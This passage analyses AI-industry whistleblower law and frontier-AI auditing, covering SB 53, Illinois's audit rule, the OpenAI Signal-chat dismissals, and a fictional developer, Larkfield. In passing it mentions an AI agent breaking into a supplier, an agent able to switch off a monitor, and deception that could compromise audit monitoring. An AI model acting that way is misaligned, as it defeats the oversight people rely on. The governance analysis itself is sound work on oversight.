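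Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation and traced the inquiry to a September article about Astra. The article described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on the encrypted messaging service Signal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that the chats with Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, had disappearing messages turned on. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside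 the company.

Korbak's account concerns METR, while the press reports concern Greenblatt. The conversations may have overlapped, since METR and Redwood had both investigated the intrusion, but OpenAI did not identify in its public statement which ones it objected to.

OpenAI could have had a legitimate objection to disappearing messages even if nobody leaked anything. The attorneys general had asked it on 3 August to preserve records of concerns about its safeguards, and self-deleting chats could destroy some of those records. However, OpenAI has not publicly given this as its reason.

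The phone checks raise a separate legal question because section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking for an employee's personal messages or accounts. An exception lets employers request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, provided they use it only for that purpose. Whether the exception covers these requests would depend on how much OpenAI already knew about each person when it asked.

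Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. Constantin reports that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the intrusion that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Compared with the Signal chats, those warnings are a clearer example of the reports that California's law aims to protect, because the employees took them to people who could act on them.

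### What SB 53 requires of an employer

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. They protect a "covered employee", defined as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee may be mistaken, but needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

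These sections add five rows to the obligation register:

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline | Owner | Proof kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have no policy or contract that blocks protected reports, and do not retaliate | All frontier developers | Always | General counsel | Reviewed employment and severance templates |
| Tell covered employees their rights | All frontier developers | Permanent display, with notices to new and remote staff, or a yearly written notice | Head of human resources | Dated photographs of the display, or acknowledgements |
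| Run an anonymous internal channel | Large ones | Always | Chief compliance officer | Case log, results of test reports |
| Update the reporter on the investigation and any action taken | Large ones | Monthly | Investigator | Copy of each message, with its date |
| Share reports and responses with officers and directors | Large ones | Quarterly | Chief compliance officer | Board papers, names of anyone excluded |

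A company can update an anonymous reporter through a web mailbox that opens with a case number. It has to post the update even if the reporter never logs in, because otherwise it cannot show that it met the deadline. It might write only that the investigator has interviewed two people and expects test logs next week. If the reporter accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the rule on quarterly sharing does not apply to that person, so the secretary may need to prepare two versions of the board papers.

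The company should send the notice of rights to all staff, including those who are probably not covered. A list of covered employees would take time to maintain, and anyone left off it could argue that the company had concealed their rights.

Employees enforce these employment rules by suing the company. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not apply to these rules.

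### Who has to prove what

An employee who sues under section 1107.1 must first show that her protected report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her, though it need not be the main reason. She must show this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. Under California's standard jury instructions, clear and convincing evidence must make a fact "highly probable".

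California already used this two-step test in its general whistleblower law. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint salesman said his employer dismissed him for reporting that his manager had told him to mistint slow-selling paint. The company cited his poor sales. The state's Supreme Court held that he did not have to prove this explanation was false, because an employer can have a real complaint about an employee's work and still dismiss him partly for making a report.

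How the company has treated similar breaches is therefore important. Suppose a researcher reports a missing safety test, and a month later the developer dismisses her for sending a confidential slide to an outsider. The developer would have a good defence if it had also dismissed four people who committed the same breach but had reported nothing. If those four had received only warnings, a judge could easily conclude that the developer would not have dismissed her without the report. A written policy against sharing slides would help the developer much less than a record of enforcing it consistently.

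OpenAI faced a similar dispute after it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another researcher, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner had sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity, and the company told him that it would not have fired him without the memo. If a court accepted evidence of that kind today, it would satisfy the first step and probably defeat the company's case on the second. OpenAI said at the time that his concerns had not led to his departure.

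Korbak, Wang and Balesni would need to identify a protected report before any of this applied. The Free Press Journal, citing the Journal, reports that they campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to outside scrutiny. Arguing for a better policy does not necessarily disclose a danger or a violation, so a court would need to know what they told their managers and when.

### Would the law protect a conversation with an outside evaluator?

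The table compares section 1107.1 with section 1102.5, the older law that protects employees in every industry.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Covered employees of frontier developers | All employees |
| Subject | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
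| Recipients | Attorney General; a federal authority; a person with authority over the employee; another covered employee able to investigate, discover or correct the problem | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body conducting an investigation; a person with authority over the employee; another employee able to investigate, discover or correct the problem |
| Suspected reports | Not mentioned | Protects an employee whose employer believes she has reported or may report |

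An outside evaluator is a private organisation, not a government agency, and it ordinarily has no authority over the company's staff. Its people are not the company's employees either, even when they have employee-like access, as six METR staff do at Anthropic. Under the plain wording of either section, an employee who tells only an evaluator about a danger probably has no protection, even if the danger is real.

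If the company had ordered staff to answer the evaluator's questions, her lawyer could still argue that the evaluator had authority over them for that purpose. This stretches the word "authority", but a company that orders its staff to be candid and then punishes them for it would be an unsympathetic defendant. She could also claim wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy, a doctrine that California's courts developed. She would have to base that claim on a policy found in a statute or the constitution, and the legislature's omission of evaluators from the list would count against her.

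Her better argument usually concerns what she said before she spoke to the evaluator. If she had already told her manager that a monitor was not running, the law protects that report, and she can argue that the report contributed to her dismissal even if the company cites only the later conversation. Section 1102.5 also applies if the company fired her because it expected her to go to the authorities next.

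Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job only partly helps him. Section 1102.5 protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a safety researcher does not lose protection because reporting risks is part of his job. But the recipient must still be one the statute lists. An exception also covers employers who act against staff for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. OpenAI would very likely rely on that exception if it could show that the three researchers had passed on secret model designs, but they deny sharing anything confidential.

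Section 1107.1 also does not mention Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports under the same act. An employee who reports an incident there has to rely on section 1102.5, and therefore needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke a law or rule. If a frightening event broke no rule, she might be protected for telling the Attorney General but not for telling Cal OES, so she would be safer sending the report to both.

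A company can close the evaluator gap itself. Larkfield, the fictional developer, could promise in its published framework that staff may discuss safety freely with evaluators it has appointed, under the evaluators' confidentiality agreements. If Larkfield then punished an employee for such a conversation, it would breach its framework, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. The employee would not receive the penalty, but she would have written permission to show a court.

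### Is the coverage too narrow?

The definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might see a danger. For example, an infrastructure engineer who rebuilds a crashed server and finds notes left by an AI agent may have no responsibility for safety incidents, and so may not be covered. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported a legal violation, but not if she reported a danger that involved no violation. The case for wider coverage is that safety staff are few and depend on what colleagues like her notice.

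Contractors have less protection than employees. Earlier versions of SB 53 also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final act dropped them. If a contractor had noticed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off and told the company, section 1107.1 would not have stopped Anthropic from ending the contractor's access. California's working group on frontier AI had pointed out in 2025 that covering contractors and other third parties could improve accountability.

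There are also reasons for the narrower rule. Safety staff are the most likely to recognise a catastrophic risk, and a company can train a defined group more thoroughly than its whole workforce. Protecting more employees would also make ordinary dismissals riskier for the employer, which might respond by telling fewer people about its most dangerous work. Section 1102.5 already protects other employees who report lawbreaking.

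These arguments justify limiting which outsiders can receive secrets better than they justify excluding the engineer or the contractor, who could both report to a manager without disclosing anything outside the company. Protecting everyone who works on frontier models when they report internally would place little burden on developers, who would also learn more from the reports.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

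OpenAI's current policy followed a dispute over its exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to change the terms. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan later raised the clauses in a letter to him. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

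In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms, and said it was removing them.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) covers an open letter that more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that June. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline. SB 53 later gave covered employees an anonymous internal channel and protected reports to some authorities. It did not protect reports to an independent organisation, the type of recipient at issue in Korbak's case.

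OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It gives staff several internal ways to raise concerns besides the hotline, prohibits retaliation and confirms that staff can report concerns to government agencies. The reporting process in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mainly covers breaches of that policy and lets staff bypass the Responsible Scaling Officer. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

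OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of misconduct, while Anthropic's is more specific about what happens when a report concerns the person in charge. Neither company appears to treat a conversation with an outside evaluator as a protected report. After October, OpenAI needs more than most companies to tell its staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, which applications they may use, and who can answer questions the same day.

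### Illinois, Europe and Congress

The employee protections in Illinois's AI act start on 1 January 2027, but the state's general Whistleblower Act may matter more for evaluators. As amended in 2025, it protects employees who report, in good faith, a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to, among others, a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. An evaluator working under contract could well qualify as a recipient. An employee in Chicago might therefore be protected for a conversation with an evaluator, while a colleague in San Francisco who had the same conversation would not be.

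The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive reaches further, covering contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, whereas California requires monthly updates. Once a reporter shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public is in imminent danger. It is unclear whether any of this would help an employee in California.

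The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would bring the rest of the United States closer to that standard. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at AI companies who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about legal violations or dangers, and would stop employers from making them waive these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

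### What managers need to learn

Most managers at an AI company will never read section 1107.1, but any of them can receive a protected report. The law does not require an employee to use a form or call herself a whistleblower. A remark to her manager in a corridor can be a disclosure to a person with authority over her, so training should start with examples of how staff speak. The question "Are we sure the monitor was on?" may be a report, and so may a joke in a chat about a test that nobody ran.

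The manager should then pass the remark on to someone outside the team within a day. Managers often want to check the facts first, particularly if the concern looks mistaken. That can delay a report for weeks, and it leaves the decision to a person whose own work may be at fault. A short note with the employee's words, the date and the project is enough. The manager should tell the employee about the note and thank her, without promising an outcome.

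If a report is anonymous, managers must not try to find out who wrote it. Many would break this rule without meaning to, for instance by asking in a meeting whether anyone knows where a complaint came from. Comparing writing styles and checking who opened a document are worse breaches. An investigator who needs more information can ask for it through the anonymous mailbox.

Nobody should discipline a person who has raised a concern until someone independent has reviewed the decision. This rule conflicts with anonymity, because the company cannot apply it to reporters it cannot identify. Larkfield can avoid the problem by having an independent reviewer check every proposed dismissal, demotion or removal of access in its safety and security teams, so that a review does not indicate whether the person has reported a concern. If those teams have 150 people and 12 such decisions a year, the reviewer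 has about one case a month.

The reviewer should work outside the employee's reporting line and be able to block the decision. She needs the policy, the evidence of the breach, and a list of what the company did in similar cases. She should also ask who proposed the discipline, what that person knew about any concerns, and when.

### A remark at Larkfield

On Tuesday 1 June 2027, an engineer who tests Larkfield's models is discussing holiday dates with her manager. As she leaves, she says she still doubts that the monitor was running during the March cyber tests. The manager thinks she is wrong, but he sends her words to the compliance officer that afternoon and tells the engineer he has done so.

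On 10 June an anonymous report arrives with more detail about the same tests. The manager recognises a phrase and is fairly sure who wrote it, but he keeps this to himself. The compliance officer assigns an investigator from outside the testing team, posts the first update by 10 July, and includes the report in the directors' papers for the quarter ending 30 June.

On 21 June the security team finds that the engineer has emailed a slide about a model's design to an outside evaluator. Larkfield had appointed the evaluator, but the slide was not on the list of approved documents. The head of security proposes to dismiss the engineer and asks to inspect her personal phone.

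The reviewer refuses the phone request for now, because the email came from a work account and nothing suggests that the engineer used her phone. The reviewer then looks at earlier cases and sees that Larkfield had found five employees in the previous two years who sent unapproved documents to outsiders. It dismissed one, who had sold the material to a competitor, and gave the other four written warnings. The engineer's case is similar to those four, because she sent a single slide to somebody bound by confidentiality.

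Larkfield gives her a written warning and explains how to get documents approved. If it had dismissed her, she could have pointed to her remark on 1 June, the dismissal three weeks later and the four warnings, and Larkfield would have struggled to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The result would be different if she had posted the design on a public website, because Larkfield could then point to a far more serious breach. It should still record why the penalty had nothing to do with her report.

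The investigation of the monitor continues separately. In August the investigator finds that the monitor was off during two of the eleven March test runs. Larkfield posts that finding in the anonymous mailbox and opens a corrective action. The warning over the slide does not affect whether the engineer was right about the monitor.

### Evidence on hotlines and training

Most research on reporting systems concerns financial fraud and harassment, so it applies only indirectly to AI safety. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners reviewed 1,921 fraud cases for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*. Tips had exposed 43 per cent of them, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The review covered only detected frauds, so it does not show how much fraud companies miss.

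Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal reports from American public companies. Companies where use of the reporting system was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements. The study was observational, and employees may report more at companies that already handle problems well, which could explain some of the difference. The findings are still reasonable evidence that a board should not treat a rise in reports as bad news.

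A reporting channel also has to work. For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with queries about possible misconduct. About a fifth had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that rejected messages. A developer can check for such obstacles by sending its own channel a harmless test report every quarter and timing the reply.

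Hotlines do not remove the danger of retaliation. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees they could identify as having exposed a fraud, 82 per cent had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These cases were unusually prominent, and the figure is presumably lower for employees who quietly tell a manager about a missing test. But employees hear about the prominent cases, so the dismissals at OpenAI could discourage reports even if the company was within its rights.

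The evidence on training managers is more limited. *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) covers 805 American companies over three decades. The share of women in management tended to rise after companies trained managers to recognise harassment and intervene. After companies introduced formal grievance procedures, the share tended to fall for some groups of women, a decline that Dobbin and Kalev link to retaliation against those who complained. The share of women in management is only an indirect measure of whether a reporting system works, and the companies chose their own programmes, so the programmes may not have caused these changes. The findings still support training managers before relying on a hotline, because a complaint usually reaches a manager however it is made.

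## The Illinois audit rule: internal audit and outside auditors

Employees can report only the failures they notice. If the engineer at Larkfield, the fictional developer, had not wondered aloud whether a monitor was running, the company might never have checked. Auditors look for problems that nobody has reported. From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins calls this requirement a first, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a shift from disclosure to verification.

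### What the auditor checks

Section 10(d) of the act, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, contains the audit rule. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk, false statements and redactions. Section 10 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer kept the commitments it made there.

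The audit does not cover the act's sections on incident reports, ownership disclosures and employee protection. A developer could therefore miss the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident and still receive a clean audit, unless it has promised in its framework to meet every legal reporting deadline. In that case, a late report would breach the framework.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in such specialists if it has done so before. A new audit firm may find this condition harder to meet, even if its founders are experts.

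Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. An audit firm that owns shares in Larkfield is ineligible, and Larkfield cannot offer a bonus for a clean report. For the auditor's individual staff, the act requires only that the report list their conflicts of interest, so an engineer who still holds shares in a former employer could apparently help audit that company. The act does not mention consulting work, and it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count as a financial interest.

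The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to show later how she reached her conclusions. The act does not expressly give her a right to interview staff or test a model, so she should ask for both in the contract.

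### What counts as substantial compliance

The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, and describe and explain any material deviations. The act defines neither term. Suppose Larkfield's framework contains 60 testable promises, and Larkfield kept 57 on time and two late but skipped a promised biological-weapons test before a release. It kept 95 per cent of its promises on time, but ensuring that such tests were done was one of the main reasons for having a framework.

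American contract law has a similar idea, "substantial performance", under which courts ask whether one side gave the other essentially what they had agreed. An auditor who took that approach would probably conclude that Larkfield had not substantially complied. Ten late updates to a web page, however, might not prevent a favourable conclusion. Before the work starts, Larkfield and its auditor should agree in writing how to weigh deviations, because once the results are known the company will want a test that it passes.

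A favourable conclusion does not protect the company from penalties. The Attorney General can sue a developer for failing to comply with its own framework even if it complied substantially, although the severity of the violation affects the size of the penalty. An auditor could therefore give Larkfield a favourable opinion and, in the same report, describe the deviation that leads to a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer can also be penalised for failing to have an audit, but not for receiving an unfavourable one.

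In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior people in charge real power. The auditor explains the audit methods, lists everyone who took part and describes how the firm manages conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it, with any permitted redactions, along with a high-level summary, and send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can leave the redactions in place. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

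The act does not set a deadline for the auditor to finish or define the period the audit covers. Larkfield could have its first audit cover January to September 2028. If the report arrived on 15 November, Larkfield would have until 15 December to publish and file it. A developer that audited the whole calendar year would probably not publish its report until 2029.

### The case for an internal audit unit

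Illinois does not require developers to have internal auditors. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that they need them anyway, mainly because the board's non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A head of internal audit can tell these directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how dangerous the company's models are.

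Schuett expected internal auditors to find weaknesses that the people doing the work had missed or preferred to ignore. Researchers who want to release a model may play down a worrying test result. They may also never test for some dangerous capabilities, or rely on laboratory tests that poorly predict what a model does in ordinary use. An auditor could challenge these choices, and could also attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the forms.

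He also suggested that internal auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, since they are independent of management but can see confidential information, though he acknowledged that this is not a typical role for them. Larkfield's internal auditors need to test whether the reporting channel works, so if they also ran it, somebody else would have to audit it.

Schuett's article describes three limits on what internal audit can do. One is that auditors take up senior researchers' time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thought an internal auditor might have found flaws that added weeks or months. He countered that rushed releases are expensive too, citing the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. That example supports the commercial case for auditing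 better than the safety case, since a wrong answer in a demonstration endangers nobody.

Senior management can also compromise the internal auditors' independence. Even if the head of internal audit formally reports to the board, a chief executive can influence her budget, her access to meetings and her next job. Schuett therefore wanted outside auditors as well. He was also concerned that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so he recommended both training auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing.

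When Schuett wrote the article, he had found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit unit. He cited studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. The argument for internal audit at AI developers depends more on the failures in the earlier cases, such as the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

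### Four design choices

Schuett left open how a company should set up the unit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit and what information they can access.

Auditors can examine models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, for instance by checking whether a filter blocks harmful requests when someone tries hard to defeat it. But it requires scarce experts, can delay a release and quickly goes out of date. System audits cover matters such as access to model weights, logging and incident response. They can use established computer security methods and their findings stay current longer, but they do not show how dangerous the model is.

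Governance audits are the cheapest because they rely mostly on documents and interviews, but they can give false comfort. Gomez and colleagues point to Equifax, the credit agency that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not patched a known weakness. An AI developer could similarly have excellent records of who approved a safeguard that was never switched on, so its auditors need to cover all three areas over time.

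**Staffing.** An in-house audit team knows the company and can review sensitive material without sending it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside provider can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology and needs wider access to secrets. It may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. They note that the British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced team, then combined in-house and outside staff, and had largely moved the work in-house by 2024.

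A mixed team can still fail if nobody knows who is responsible for acting on a finding. If a contractor discovers that logs are missing, the head of internal audit has to make sure that someone fixes the problem after the contractor leaves.

Auditors usually review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI releases occur about every 110 days, so roughly three could pass between annual audits. More frequent audits would catch more problems but take researchers away from safety work. Updating the audit plan takes far fewer resources than conducting more audits, because it mostly requires the head of audit's time. A developer can review its plan every quarter, keep some days free for an unexpected review lasting six to eight weeks, and automate checks on logs and access.

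It is fairly safe to give auditors access to organisation charts and policies, but these show only what a company intends to do. Detailed procedures reveal more about how its defences work. Incident records and interviews show whether staff follow those procedures. Model weights and technical logs provide the strongest evidence about the technology but would do the most damage if they leaked.

Gomez and colleagues recommend giving each auditor only the access she needs, with secure rooms for the most sensitive material. They cite an arrangement in which OpenAI let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If the company refuses access even on these terms, the auditor should state that she can offer only limited assurance. The board should ask about those refusals, because a clean report gives little assurance if the auditor could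 not see the riskiest system.

### A year of preparation at Larkfield

In December 2026 Larkfield's board approves an internal audit plan for the year before the Illinois duty begins. The company has a head of internal audit and two auditors, who together can spend 400 days on testing. The plan uses 320 of those days and keeps 80 for unexpected work.

| Quarter of 2027 | What Larkfield tests | Who tests it | In-house days | What the board receives |
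|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Governance: whether each promise in the framework has an owner and proof, and who can stop a release | In-house auditors | 70 | Promises that lack an owner or evidence |
| April to June | The 24 March release, from the first capability test to the transparency report | In-house auditors, with outside evaluators repeating some tests | 90 | Findings, with any objections from the release team |
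| July to September | Systems: access to weights, logging, monitors and settings that can switch off safeguards | In-house auditors and outside security specialists, on Larkfield's premises | 90 | Failed controls, with an owner and deadline for each repair |
| October to December | Rehearsal of the Illinois audit and retests of earlier repairs | An outside firm for the rehearsal, in-house auditors for the retests | 70 | Draft opinion on substantial compliance, overdue repairs, candidates for outside auditor |

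Gomez and colleagues spend the first 100 days of their sample plan on tests of dangerous hacking ability. Larkfield starts with governance instead, because the Illinois auditor must assess its controls and a promise that nobody is responsible for keeping is likely to cause problems in every later quarter. A developer that already had a worrying test result should examine the model first.

The auditors apply the clause-by-clause test from the OpenAI case to both the framework and section 10. In the second quarter they check all 11 cyber tests that Larkfield ran in March, because a small sample could miss the two that ran while the monitor was off.

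After the agent's break-in at a supplier on 3 May, the head of internal audit takes 40 days from the reserve in the audit plan, starts an unscheduled review on 10 May and reports to the board by 5 July. Her team checks whether Larkfield preserved the evidence, met the reporting deadlines and let someone outside the testing team decide when work could resume. It does not repeat the engineers' investigation. Gomez and colleagues' paper gives a sample audit finding about lost evidence, in which a company deleted the context of flagged conversations before investigators could examine it.

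The firm that conducts the rehearsal should not become the Illinois auditor, because it would then be judging the results of its own advice. The board's audit committee, rather than the chief executive, should choose the outside auditor in December. The auditor can use the internal team's files to learn where things are, but should repeat some of the team's tests, because an audit that relied on the team's conclusions would in effect give the public Larkfield's assessment of itself.

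### How much confidence an audit can give

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor mostly trusts what the company provides, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive her.

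| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What she could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through an interface, plus some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems in more depth, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
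| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-1 was already achievable, that AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year, and that AAL-4 was infeasible with existing technology. The cost figures are loose estimates, and several co-authors work for organisations that could sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

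The Illinois act does not specify a level. Its rules on internal controls and unredacted documents point towards the organisational side of AAL-2. But AAL-2 also involves interviews, tests of several systems and an attempt to reproduce some of the company's evaluations, none of which the act expressly requires. An auditor could arguably satisfy the act by reading documents for a few weeks without testing a model, which would fall below AAL-1 on the technical side.

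The rule therefore permits an AAL-2 audit but probably guarantees only AAL-1 with better documentation. It does not require AAL-3, which involves continuous monitoring and an auditor paid by someone other than the company. Larkfield could ask for AAL-2 in its contract and have the auditor state the level in her report. That audit would cost about $1 million, roughly the maximum penalty for a first failure to have an audit, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for AAL-2.

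Which systems an audit covers matters as much as how deeply it examines them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly approve a company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. In Illinois, the framework must cover internal use, so the auditor has a reason to ask for a list of every frontier model, including those without a public name.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

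Outside evaluators have recently gained much closer access than the Illinois act guarantees. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI still described outside assessments as model evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, its safety claims. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

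Anthropic went further that October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had employee-like access. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

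METR's access at Anthropic looks stronger, since an evaluator who can look around like an employee may find a problem that nobody thought to include in a contract. OpenAI brings in four organisations with different methods, so one may catch what another misses. But their agreed scopes can leave gaps. If one assessor studies deception and another studies a model's internal workings, both may miss that a contractor platform has no filter.

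The right to delay publication could also matter. Suppose an assessor finds in March that an AI agent can switch off a monitor. Holding the report for two weeks while engineers repair the monitor protects the public, but holding it until after an April launch would deprive customers of information they needed before using the model. An agreement should therefore set a maximum delay and let the assessor disclose that a delay is in force.

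The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because they work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. An embedded evaluator might not make a good Illinois auditor. The framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risk, so as auditor METR would have to judge whether Anthropic had properly used METR's services. A separate auditor could read the evaluators' reports and check whether the company acted on them.

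### Will a paid auditor please the company?

If a company can choose another auditor next year, the prospect of losing the contract may give its current auditor a reason to write a clean report, even without a bonus for doing so. The best evidence on this problem comes from industrial pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year randomised trial in the state of Gujarat.

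According to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, the trial covered 473 industrial plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 in the existing system, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. They randomly assigned auditors to the other 233 and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the assigned auditors could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

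In the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true share was 59 per cent. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. This fall was modest, but it matters because the reform changed only the audits.

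| | Gujarat's existing system | Reformed system | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The plant | Central pool | The developer |
| How the fee works | Agreed with the plant | Fixed | Agreed with the developer, but cannot depend on the result |
| Independent repeat checks | Not part of the system | Random sample | Not required |
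| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |

The Illinois system is more like the one that failed. Its rules against shared financial interests and payment by result are useful, but the company can still choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and hire someone else the following year. The researchers changed several things at once in the trial, so it does not show which part of the reform mattered most or whether random assignment alone would solve the problem.

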